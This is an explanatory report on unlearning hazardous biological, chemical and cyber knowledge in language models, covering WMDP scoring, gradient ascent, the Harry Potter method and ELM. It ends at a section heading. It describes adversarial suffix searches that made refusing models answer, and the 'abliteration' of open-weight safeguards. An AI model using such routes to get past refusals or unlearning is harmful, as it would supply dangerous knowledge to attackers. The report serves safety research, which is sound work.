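# Targeted unlearning of hazardous knowledge in language models, and what remains afterwards

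## What is to be removed, and how removal is scored

Targeted unlearning edits a trained language model so that it no longer supplies one body of knowledge, while everything else it learned stays usable. The wider field, machine unlearning, developed in response to privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete a record, the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen that record. From about 2023, researchers tried to do the same with whole subjects. This report covers subjects that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

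Removing a subject from a model requires first deciding what the subject includes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three bands. The lowest is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do or the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware. The highest is working instructions for a weapon or for an attack on a power grid. The middle band is expert material, such as advanced virology or the reverse engineering of software, which legitimate researchers use every day and an attacker would also need. Li and colleagues want to remove the highest band and keep the lowest. They do this by testing for and removing the middle band, partly because a public set of questions about the highest band would spread dangerous knowledge.

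Removing expert knowledge of virology or exploit analysis from a model denies it to vaccine researchers and network defenders as well as attackers. For this reason, Li and colleagues favor offensive topics for removal (erasing biosafety protocols would be counterproductive). They also suggest that a company serve the edited model to the public and keep the unedited one for vetted users.

### Refusal and erasure

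The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests. The knowledge needed to answer them remains in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, which they put to Yi-34B, an openly available chat model. The model declined both, but an automatic search for extra text to attach to each question got it to answer in fewer than 50 steps. Although the demonstration covers only two questions, it shows that a model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge to answer it.

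Some evidence from inside the model fits this. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) compared a model's representations of harmful instructions before and after a standard form of safety training and found little change. They interpret this to mean that the model processes the request much as it did before and changes its response only at the last moment, though they call the check a loose one.

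Erasure is meant to go further than refusal, leaving a model with no hazardous knowledge to reveal even if an attacker gets past its refusals. A particular edit may not achieve this. Easley and Farquhar concede that their own method may have made the knowledge inexpressible without removing it. A developer could also keep dangerous texts out of the training data, but Li and colleagues point out that most people who use a model have no say in its original training, and that later training can bring the material back.

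The difference between refusal and erasure matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's hardware. In October 2026 Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, described her team's evaluation of several open-weight models. Their capabilities were close to those of frontier systems, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gave no figure for the cost, but said many capable actors could do the same. The practice is known as "abliteration", and CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counted more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

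Guerra also stressed that getting information out of a model is only a small part of carrying out an attack, so none of this makes a downloaded model a weapon. But refusal training protects an open-weight model only against people who don't disable it. Erasure would still protect the model after someone had tampered with the refusals. However, a person who holds the weights can also train the missing knowledge back in, and Li and colleagues say their work does not solve this. Erasure would therefore be most useful in open-weight models, where it is also hardest to make it last.

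### The working parts of an edit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden activation. In Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, each vector has 3,584 entries. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. An edit can change these probabilities directly or change the activations that lead to them.

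Either way, the editor needs two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains text on which the model's behaviour should not change. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind their own test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive-security content, and kept those that scored 9 or more. They did not train on the questions themselves. The forget set has to represent a whole field, including the parts it doesn't cover, whereas in unlearning for privacy the editor can identify the exact record to remove.

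Li and colleagues' method worked better when the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, than when it was harmless text from the same field as the forget set, such as general biology. They had collected same-field sets, which are the natural choice, but text too close to the forget set tended to teach the model again what the edit had just removed. However, a general encyclopedia contains little about where safe virology ends and dangerous virology begins.

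Retraining every weight takes a lot of compute, so many editors train a low-rank adapter instead. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 numbers to train. Anyone who publishes a model edited this way has to merge the product into the weights first, because users could otherwise leave it off.

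### Why lowering the probability is not enough

The most direct way to make a model forget a text is to run its training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a loss, the average surprise of the model at each token of the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Ordinary training lowers $L$, which cannot fall below zero, its value when every token has probability 1. Gradient ascent changes the weights in the opposite direction to raise $L$ on the forget set. This is equivalent to minimising $-L$, which has no lower bound because $L$ can rise without limit. Each halving of a token's probability adds another 0.69 to that token's loss, whether the probability goes from a half to a quarter or from one in a billion to one in two billion.

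The gradient makes matters worse. Its size at the correct token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability $p$, is proportional to $1 - p$. Ordinary training shrinks this gradient by raising $p$ toward 1, but gradient ascent lowers $p$ toward 0, which brings the gradient close to its maximum. The strongest gradients therefore come from text the model has already stopped producing, and they change weights the model also uses for harmless text.

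The same formula shows that as the erased token loses probability, every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability that token already had, so the most likely alternative gains the most. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so this alternative might be a synonym for the erased term, in which case little has changed, or an unrelated token such as a comma.

A common repair, "gradient difference", combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Easley and Farquhar ran it on Gemma 2 9B with question-and-answer pairs on cybersecurity, and the loss on the forget set rose by 35.5. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so a model that knew nothing and gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 12.5 (using natural logarithms). The edited model's loss was nearly three times as high because it rated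 the right answers as far less likely than random tokens, rather than simply becoming ignorant of them.

Yet its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Meanwhile the loss on harmless computing text rose by 1.9, which makes a typical correct token there about a seventh as likely as before. Easley and Farquhar limited this damage by ending any run once the loss on a held-out sample of harmless text passed 3, the level at which output stopped being fully coherent. Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable model from Meta, showed the same pattern with smaller rises in loss. Its loss rose by 5.2 on the forget set and 1.1 on the retain set, while its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Ascent alone would not have had a retain set to limit the damage.

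Most later methods therefore train the model toward an anchor, which is a benign concept, text, prompt or activation that takes the place of the erased concept (the knowledge to be removed). This gives the training objective the lower bound it lacked, because the distance between the model's behaviour and the anchor cannot fall below zero. Suppose the erased concept were chess. The anchor could be random noise, in which case training pushes the hidden activations on chess text toward a fixed random vector, as in RMU, the method that Li and colleagues released with their benchmark. It could be generic words, so that "bishop" and "castling" become "piece" and "move", or a nearby concept, such as draughts. It could also be a novice's answers, meaning what someone who had never played chess would write next. None of these is obviously the right choice. Easley and Farquhar remark that for biological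 weapons it is easier to give examples of bad output than to say how an ignorant model would have replied.

### The questions

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, working from descriptions of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Further reviewers went through the biology and chemistry questions for anything too sensitive to print. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, gives 4,157 questions, so the earliest published scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.)

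The questions fall into three parts of very different sizes. The percentages below are the accuracies Li and colleagues measured before any unlearning on two open-weight chat models and GPT-4, all from 2023.

| Part | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 63.7% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 64.7% |

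To score a model, the tester shows it a question with four options and counts the letter from A to D that the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model can't choose "I don't know", so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% by chance.

The name includes the word "proxy" because most of the questions concern precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous material. To check whether such questions are a good substitute, Li and colleagues used a private test of 122 biology questions that they had removed from the set as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the biology part, though it covers only one model and one method, and there is no equivalent test for the cybersecurity part. Li and colleagues also warn that, while a model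 that scores low probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, one that scores high may still be unable to combine its facts into a plan.

Chemistry is in the benchmark for measurement only. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. They say little more, but the questions suggest a reason. General knowledge of the materials and their properties accounts for 127 of the 408 chemistry questions, nearly a third, and a model that lost this knowledge would be a worse chemistry tutor without being much safer. Because chemistry was not a target, its score shows how far an edit spills over. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an older method that weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, targeted only biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B, but the model's chemistry score also fell, from 45.8%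 to 33.8%.

Researchers usually check what the model keeps with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, where chance is again 25%. A good edit lowers the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. However, the MMLU average can hide damage to a single subject. If all subjects counted equally, a 25-point drop in one would lower the average by less than half a point, so Li and colleagues also report separate scores for the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge, including virology and computer security.

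It can also miss the loss of fluent language altogether. In the gradient-difference run on Gemma, with harmless text a good deal less predictable than before, MMLU went up by 0.9 points. Li and colleagues tested a method called SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set as far as possible from the original ones, a close relative of gradient ascent. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, which sounds like a moderate injury. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model could still pick a letter but could no longer hold a conversation. (SCRUB may have had a bad day for another reason too: it tends to do poorly when the forget set holds only part of the relevant training data.)

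### Reading a score

A score of 25% on WMDP is too low a target for unlearning, at least for cybersecurity. Easley and Farquhar had people rate a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, and the raters judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which tool compresses files. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer questions like these correctly.

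Gemma 2 9B began with 58% accuracy on the cybersecurity questions. Suppose that after a perfect edit it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and still gets 58% of the 20 harmless ones. Its score is then

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The floor is therefore about 30%, five points above the 25% expected from guessing. That gap is too large to be noise, because luck alone moves a guesser's score on all 1,987 questions by only about one point in either direction. A model that scored 25% would have lost the harmless material too, and ranking methods by lowest score would reward that loss.

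The 58% in the second term is a cautious assumption, because the harmless questions tend to be the basic ones, and Gemma answered all three published examples correctly. If it could answer every harmless question, the floor would rise to 47 out of 128, or 37%, the same score as Easley and Farquhar's own method. With only 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, which puts the cautious floor between 28% and 32%. Other raters might also disagree about which questions are harmless, but the benchmark's own categories give the sample's 16% some support, since Li and colleagues file 271 of the cybersecurity questions (14%) under background knowledge.

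The floor also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If that accuracy is $a$ and a share $f$ of the questions is harmless, the floor is $0.25 + f(a - 0.25)$. Zephyr-7B started at 44%, so its floor on the cybersecurity questions is about 28%. Reaching the floor does not prove removal, because it shows only that the model has stopped picking the right letter. The share of harmless questions was counted only for the cybersecurity part, so the biology questions would need their own count to determine what a perfect edit should score on them.

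## Training the model toward replacement text

To train a model toward replacement text, an editor has to know what a model without the knowledge would have written at each point in the forget set. No such model exists, so the editor has to guess. Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft introduced an early method for doing this in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They chose a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels, and tried to remove it from Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta. The edit took one or two hours of GPU time, whereas the original training had taken more than 184,000, far too much to repeat without the books.

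### The Harry Potter method

Gradient ascent gave Eldan and Russinovich poor results, and they illustrate why with the line "Hello. My name is Harry". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly weakens its understanding of the words "my name is". A language model can predict most of the tokens in a novel without having read it, so lowering the probability of every token in the books mainly damages its English. They instead asked, for each token, what a model that had never read the books would have predicted, and called this the generic prediction.

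Their search for generic predictions starts, oddly, by teaching the model more Harry Potter. They trained a copy of it on the books for three further passes. This "reinforced" copy turned to the books at the slightest hint, so that it continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt came from the novels. The tokens whose scores rise in the copy are therefore likely to be peculiar to the books, and the editor can mark them down:

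$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is the list of raw scores a model gives to all possible next tokens. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that are higher in the reinforced copy than in the original model. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10, "Hermione" 9 and "Sarah" 6, and the reinforced copy gives them 11, 10 and 5.5. The formula lowers "Ron" to 5 and "Hermione" to 4, while "Sarah" stays at 6 and becomes the generic prediction.

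The formula fails if the copy's better knowledge of the plot reverses the ranking of the two friends' names. If the score for "Ron" falls to 9.8 in the copy while the score for "Hermione" rises to 11, the formula lowers only "Hermione", and "Ron" remains the top prediction with its original 10. The formula also has little effect when the prompt already names a main character, because the original model then scores the answer so highly that more training hardly changes its scores.

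Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a dictionary. They gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic counterpart for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", and Harry and Ron became Jon and Tom. The finished dictionary had about 1,500 entries. (The paper's "anchored terms" are the books' own words, whereas the anchor in the usual sense is the generic text that replaces them.)

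The method then works through the books in blocks of 512 tokens:

1. Replace every listed term in the block with its generic counterpart.
2. Run the original model on the translated block and record its scores for each next token.
3. Run the reinforced copy on the untranslated block, and mark down every token that it scores higher than the original model did on the translation.
4. Take the highest-scoring token that remains at each position as the label.
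5. Train the original model to predict these labels when it reads the untranslated text.

The comparison in step 3 fixes both faults of the simpler formula. A model given text about Jon is unlikely to predict Ron or Hermione, so the reinforced copy now scores both names clearly higher than that model does. In one passage where the novel's wizards direct their wands, the label for "wands" was "gaze".

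If a passage says that Harry walked up to someone and introduced himself as Harry, naive translation would train the model to have Harry introduce himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model's writing inconsistent, so they left the second and later appearances of a listed term in each block out of the loss, and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

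After about 150 training steps, the edited model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero within 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. For a broader measure, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from passages of the books and grade the completions for familiarity with them, counting details unique to the books five times as much as general wizardry. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on seven standard tests of reasoning and common sense fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. GPT-4 was an unreliable grader, so they also inspected the final model's completions by hand.

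Neither the reinforced copy nor the dictionary did as well alone as the two did together. With only the reinforced copy, the edit failed even on the question of Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the combined method's low familiarity score, but it lowered accuracy on the easier set of a school science test to 0.70, compared with about 0.73 for the combined method and 0.74 before any edit.

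### Why the model could still answer questions

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks in their edited model. It still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools (crediting it to a "Harry Hex" series), and it still supplied the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. They judged that a reader could learn all the leaked information from Wikipedia. They also warned that their tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting information, and released the model so that others could try. A reply titled *The Boy Who Survived: Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported* appeared in March 2024.

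*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test of the released model, using four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. The unedited Llama 2 answered 66.4% correctly and the edited one 58.6%. Since guessing gives 25%, the edit removed only about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing. Its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 43.1%. The group that wrote the original two-option version of the questions had reached a similar conclusion.

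The low familiarity score and the high test score are compatible because they measure different things. The training taught the model to write something other than "Hogwarts" after a passage from the novels. The training text contained nothing like a multiple-choice question, so the model could still recognise "Hogwarts" among the options and reply with the right letter.

The dictionary also keeps the plot intact. After translation, Jon still attends a school of magic with his friend Tom and plays Skyball there. The dictionary has no entries for what the books express in ordinary words, such as a boy living in a cupboard under the stairs, so much of that probably passes into the labels unchanged. Llama 2 may also have learned some of what the questions cover from sources other than the books. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that this explained their own leaks, because their forget set did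 not cover things like merchandise and the theme park. No experiment in either paper separates these explanations.

The dictionary is harder to build for hazardous knowledge than for Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich concede that the novels' many invented names may have helped them, and that textbooks contain fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. Virology papers, for example, share most of their vocabulary with one another. A paper's value to an attacker may also lie in the order of the steps, which replacing the terms would not change. Eldan and Russinovich also relied on GPT-4's familiarity with Harry Potter, though early experiments suggested that a model could identify the distinctive terms without it.

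### A novice's probabilities as the anchor

Gandikota and colleagues proposed a method without a dictionary, called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which they posted in October 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It uses a language model's existing ability to imitate people with different levels of knowledge about a subject. The model gives technical continuations a higher probability when the text opens with "You are an expert in bioweapons" than when it opens with "You are a novice in bioweapons". The difference between the two sets of probabilities shows which tokens depend on expertise.

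Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule. Suppose the model has read some text $x$ and is considering a next token $v$. Let $e$ stand for the expert prompt and $n$ for the novice prompt. The probability that the expert prompt came first, given the text and the new token, is

$$P(e \mid x, v) = \frac{P(v \mid e, x)\,P(e \mid x)}{P(v \mid x)}$$

The same holds for $n$. Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(v \mid x)$ and leaves

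$$\frac{P(n \mid x, v)}{P(e \mid x, v)} = \frac{P(v \mid n, x)}{P(v \mid e, x)} \times \frac{P(n \mid x)}{P(e \mid x)}$$

The left side measures how strongly the text, with the new token added, suggests a novice rather than an expert. The last factor on the right is the same for every candidate token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. ELM multiplies the model's original probability for each token by the remaining ratio, raised to a power $\eta$ (eta) that sets the strength of the edit:

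$$P_{\text{new}}(v \mid x) \propto P(v \mid x)\left(\frac{P(v \mid n, x)}{P(v \mid e, x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

All three probabilities come from the unedited model, which processes each passage once with no prompt, once after the expert prompt and once after the novice prompt. The method needs no second model to recognise dangerous text, so Gandikota and colleagues describe the model as its own classifier.

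Here is the rule applied to three candidate tokens, A, B and C, where A is the expert's word:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the expert prompt | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After the novice prompt | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| New probability, $\eta = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| New probability, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

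With $\eta = 1$, multiplying the original probabilities by the ratios gives 0.15, 1.2 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the new probabilities. With $\eta = 0.5$, the ratios become their square roots, 0.5, 2 and 2, so the expert's word keeps more of its probability. B stays three times as likely as C because both have the same ratio.

A token that is equally likely after both prompts has a ratio of 1, so the rule multiplies its probability by 1 whatever $\eta$ is. If this holds for every plausible next token, as one would expect in the middle of a common phrase, the model's predictions don't change. ELM can therefore leave ordinary grammar alone without a list of special terms, whereas Eldan and Russinovich needed 1,500 dictionary entries and several exceptions to get a similar effect.

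The two methods are closer relatives than they look. Taking logarithms turns ELM's multiplication into addition:

$$\log P_{\text{new}} = \log P + \eta\,(\log P_{\text{novice}} - \log P_{\text{expert}}) + \text{constant}$$

If the plain model stands in for the novice, this formula has the same form as the one for the reinforced copy, with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$ and without the ReLU. Both methods compare the model with a more knowledgeable version of itself and lower the probability of tokens that version makes more likely. Eldan and Russinovich created the knowledgeable version by training, whereas Gandikota and colleagues get it from a one-line prompt. ELM also raises the probability of tokens a novice would favour, and it trains the model on the full set of new probabilities, while the Harry Potter method uses only the highest-scoring token.

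In their main experiments, Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500. If that is taken literally as the exponent, the expert's word in the example above would have almost no probability left, and B and C would split the probability 0.75 to 0.25. But if C's ratio were 1% higher than B's, C's weight relative to B would grow by a factor of about 145, giving C 98% of the probability. A tiny difference between the prompts would then outweigh the original probabilities.

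Such a large $\eta$ may make sense because, after several lines of dense virology, the next technical term is fairly predictable whoever is supposed to be writing. A short prompt at the start may therefore change its probability by only a percent or two, and a high $\eta$ amplifies that small difference. It also amplifies differences unrelated to expertise, so a token that is equally likely under both prompts can be outranked by one that is slightly more likely under the novice prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found that lower values weakened both the erasure and the side effects on general tests.

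### The three losses

The rule gives probabilities, and the editor still has to train the model to reproduce them. ELM's erase loss compares the two on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in D_{\text{erase}}}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\text{edited}}(X),\,P_{\text{new}}(X)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the edited model assigns to the next token when that token is drawn from the rule's probabilities. It is lowest when the edited model's probabilities match the rule's exactly. The biology forget set held 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters, and the cybersecurity set held 1,000.

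The retain loss does the same on harmless text, with the original model's probabilities as the goal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in D_{\text{retain}}}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\text{edited}}(X),\,P(X)\big)$$

It is unclear what this harmless text was. In a single sentence, Gandikota and colleagues say that the loss preserves behaviour on "related but safe concepts" and that the retain set contains "unrelated text". Their appendices do not list the set's contents. When they trained other methods for comparison, they used the WMDP retain sets for one and Wikitext for another on the Harry Potter task, so either is a reasonable guess. The choice could affect the results, since Li and colleagues found that training on harmless text from the same field tended to restore the erased material.

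The fluency loss deals with what happens when the edited model writes for itself. In the forget set, an expert wrote the words that come before each prediction. In free writing, the model's own strange choices become the context for its next choice, and a few odd tokens in a row can turn into gibberish. ELM therefore has the original model write new continuations under the altered probabilities, and then trains the edited model on them:

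$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p \in D_{\text{erase}}}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathrm{CE}\big(P_{\text{edited}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1}),\,P_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1})\big)\right]$$

Here $X_p$ is a prompt from the forget set and the $x_t$ are the newly generated tokens. Gandikota and colleagues append a stock remark to the prompt, calling the subject harmful and proposing a more cheerful one, and the model continues from there. The total loss is a weighted sum of the erase, retain and fluency losses.

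That stock remark means the anchor does not fully represent a novice. Gandikota and colleagues say on their project page that an edited model should act as if it had never heard of the erased concept, but a person who had never heard of it would not know it was dangerous. An ELM model that changes the subject because the subject is harmful is close to refusing, although its low test scores show that the edit goes further than a refusal. An editor could replace the stock remark or leave it out.

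Gandikota and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters in the early layers of the model. Earlier research had traced much of a model's factual recall to its early and middle layers, and in their own trials, edits there erased more than edits to later layers. For Zephyr-7B they chose layers 4 to 7. The size of the adapters made no clear difference, so they used small ones, of rank 4.

Measurements inside the edited model fit the choice of layers. On text from the forget set, its hidden activations are abnormal in size in the early layers but return to normal by the middle ones. Gandikota and colleagues take this to mean that the edit disrupts retrieval of the erased knowledge but leaves intact the later processing that produces sentences. Size is a crude measure, though, because two very different vectors can have the same length.

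### What ELM removed and what it kept

Gandikota and colleagues applied ELM to several open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the score before and after the edit. The first three columns are percentages. GPT-4o graded MT-Bench, the conversation test, on a scale up to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
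| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 7.3 → 7.1 | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 3.2 → 3.7 | 10.5 → 15.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 3.6 → 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 5.6 → 4.8 | 9.1 → 4.5 |

Zephyr-7B lost nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing in both subjects, and its MMLU score fell by 1.9 points. MMLU scores fell further for Mistral-7B and the base version of Llama 3, which had no chat training and lost 4.9 points. The Llama models also retained more biology knowledge, scoring 7 to 8 points above chance. That margin is too large to be luck, though some of it may reflect harmless knowledge that an ideal edit would also keep.

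A perfect edit should leave these models scoring about 28% on the cybersecurity questions. After ELM, all four models score 0.8 to 1.6 points below that. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, and the 28% figure is a rough estimate, but together the gaps are weak evidence that ELM removed some harmless computing knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

ELM did better at unlearning Harry Potter than the method designed for that task. Llama 2's score on the Harry Potter multiple-choice questions fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, which is still well above chance but removes about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points. We can't tell from this comparison which of ELM's features made the difference, because the two methods differ in their labels, forget sets and the layers they train.

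Reverse perplexity, the last column, measures how fluent the edited model is on the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues give the edited model a WMDP question without its options, have it generate up to 500 tokens, and compute the perplexity of that text under another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability that Llama assigns to each token. A value of 10.9 means that Llama was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones, so lower is better. On Zephyr-7B, RMU erased almost as much as ELM and kept slightly more of MMLU, but its text scored 24.8, so ELM's main advantage over RMU on that model is fluency.

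However, a low perplexity can also come from dull or repetitive text. The edited Llama 3 8B has a lower perplexity than the original, but it probably doesn't write more clearly about a subject it has lost. The samples show problems that perplexity doesn't measure. The edited Zephyr-7B answered a question about an Epstein-Barr virus protein with a rambling passage that called the virus "a form of 'computer virus'". It answered a question on reverse genetics with a page of misattributed motivational quotes, and one about a security tool with text about an aspiring programmer whose husband thinks she needs therapy. The sentences are mostly coherent and read like a chatty blog, perhaps because the model learned from web text to expect this style from a self-declared novice.

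Gandikota and colleagues also tested for knowledge that the questions might miss. At each layer of the edited Zephyr-7B, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the hidden activations. Its accuracy was close to chance at every layer. They also ran an automatic search for 20 extra tokens that would make a model begin a harmful answer. The search succeeded on the original model within 200 steps. After more than 5,000 steps, the ELM model was still producing irrelevant text, such as an advertisement for an essay-writing service. Because the search targets one prescribed opening, its failure doesn't rule out other ways of eliciting the knowledge.

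### Taking the method apart

To find out what each loss contributes, Gandikota and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B with one loss missing, or with random content in its place:

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
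| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase values | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Without the erase loss, the model still learns from the novice-like continuations, but its biology score does not change. As with Harry Potter, teaching a model to write something else when the subject comes up does little to reduce its ability to recognise a right answer. ELM lowers the score by training the model to match altered probabilities throughout the expert's own text.

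The retain loss is indispensable. When Gandikota and colleagues dropped it, MMLU fell to 23.6%, no better than guessing, and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Its WMDP scores were the lowest or nearly the lowest possible, but only because it had lost its general abilities too. An anchor gives training an endpoint but doesn't confine the damage to the erased subject, at least when $\eta$ is 500 and the changed weights are also used to process harmless text.

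Replacing the novice's probabilities with random values left biology accuracy at 57.9%, so the content of the anchor matters a great deal for that subject. It mattered little for cybersecurity, where the random version reached 28.7%, within 1.5 points of full ELM. Gandikota and colleagues don't explain the difference. Zephyr-7B may have had less cybersecurity knowledge to remove, since it began only 19 points above chance, so almost any disturbance was enough. Biology knowledge also took longer to disappear during training with the full method, which they suggest reflects the amount of knowledge in the model at the start.

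Removing the fluency loss from ELM erases slightly more knowledge, as measured by both WMDP scores, but the model then answers questions on the erased subject with rows of dots. When random Wikitext passages replace the novice-like continuations, the model writes readable sentences that have nothing to do with the question. Reverse perplexity can easily mislead here. The version with both losses randomised scores 9.5, better than full ELM, even though its sample answer is one meaningless word repeated with numbers in between.

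### Limits

Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM lowers scores on harmless subjects close to the erased one, and they expect this problem to be worst where concepts depend heavily on each other. They also report that the edited model's text is sometimes fluent but doesn't make sense. They suspect that the method changes probabilities too aggressively, which seems likely given its exponent of 500.

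The novice prompt lowers the probability of everything an expert would say better, including the textbook facts that Li and colleagues wanted to keep, and this may be part of the trouble. The project page mentions "expert in biology" as an alternative to "novice in bioweapons". In principle, such a prompt would keep the scientific register and lower the probability only of what is specific to weapons. But an expert in biology also knows much of the middle band of knowledge that WMDP tests, so the edit might leave more of the concept it is meant to erase in place.

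A model that answers like a novice can also do harm. Someone who asks an edited model about a relapsing infection may be a patient or a student. The ELM model's sample reply to such a question drifted into herpes and twelve-step programmes, and its reply about the Epstein-Barr virus was false. After a refusal, the person would at least have known to look elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about whether small adapters change a model deeply enough. Gur-Arieh, Barez and Geva (2025), who propose a rival method that works on a model's parameters, consider fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and the editing of single facts "either too coarse, too shallow, or ineffective". ELM's probe results are some evidence against shallowness, because a purely superficial edit should leave the right answers readable somewhere in the middle layers. But a linear probe detects only knowledge that the activations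 encode in a simple form, and Gandikota and colleagues did not test how quickly further training would restore the erased subjects.

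## Redirecting the model's internal activations

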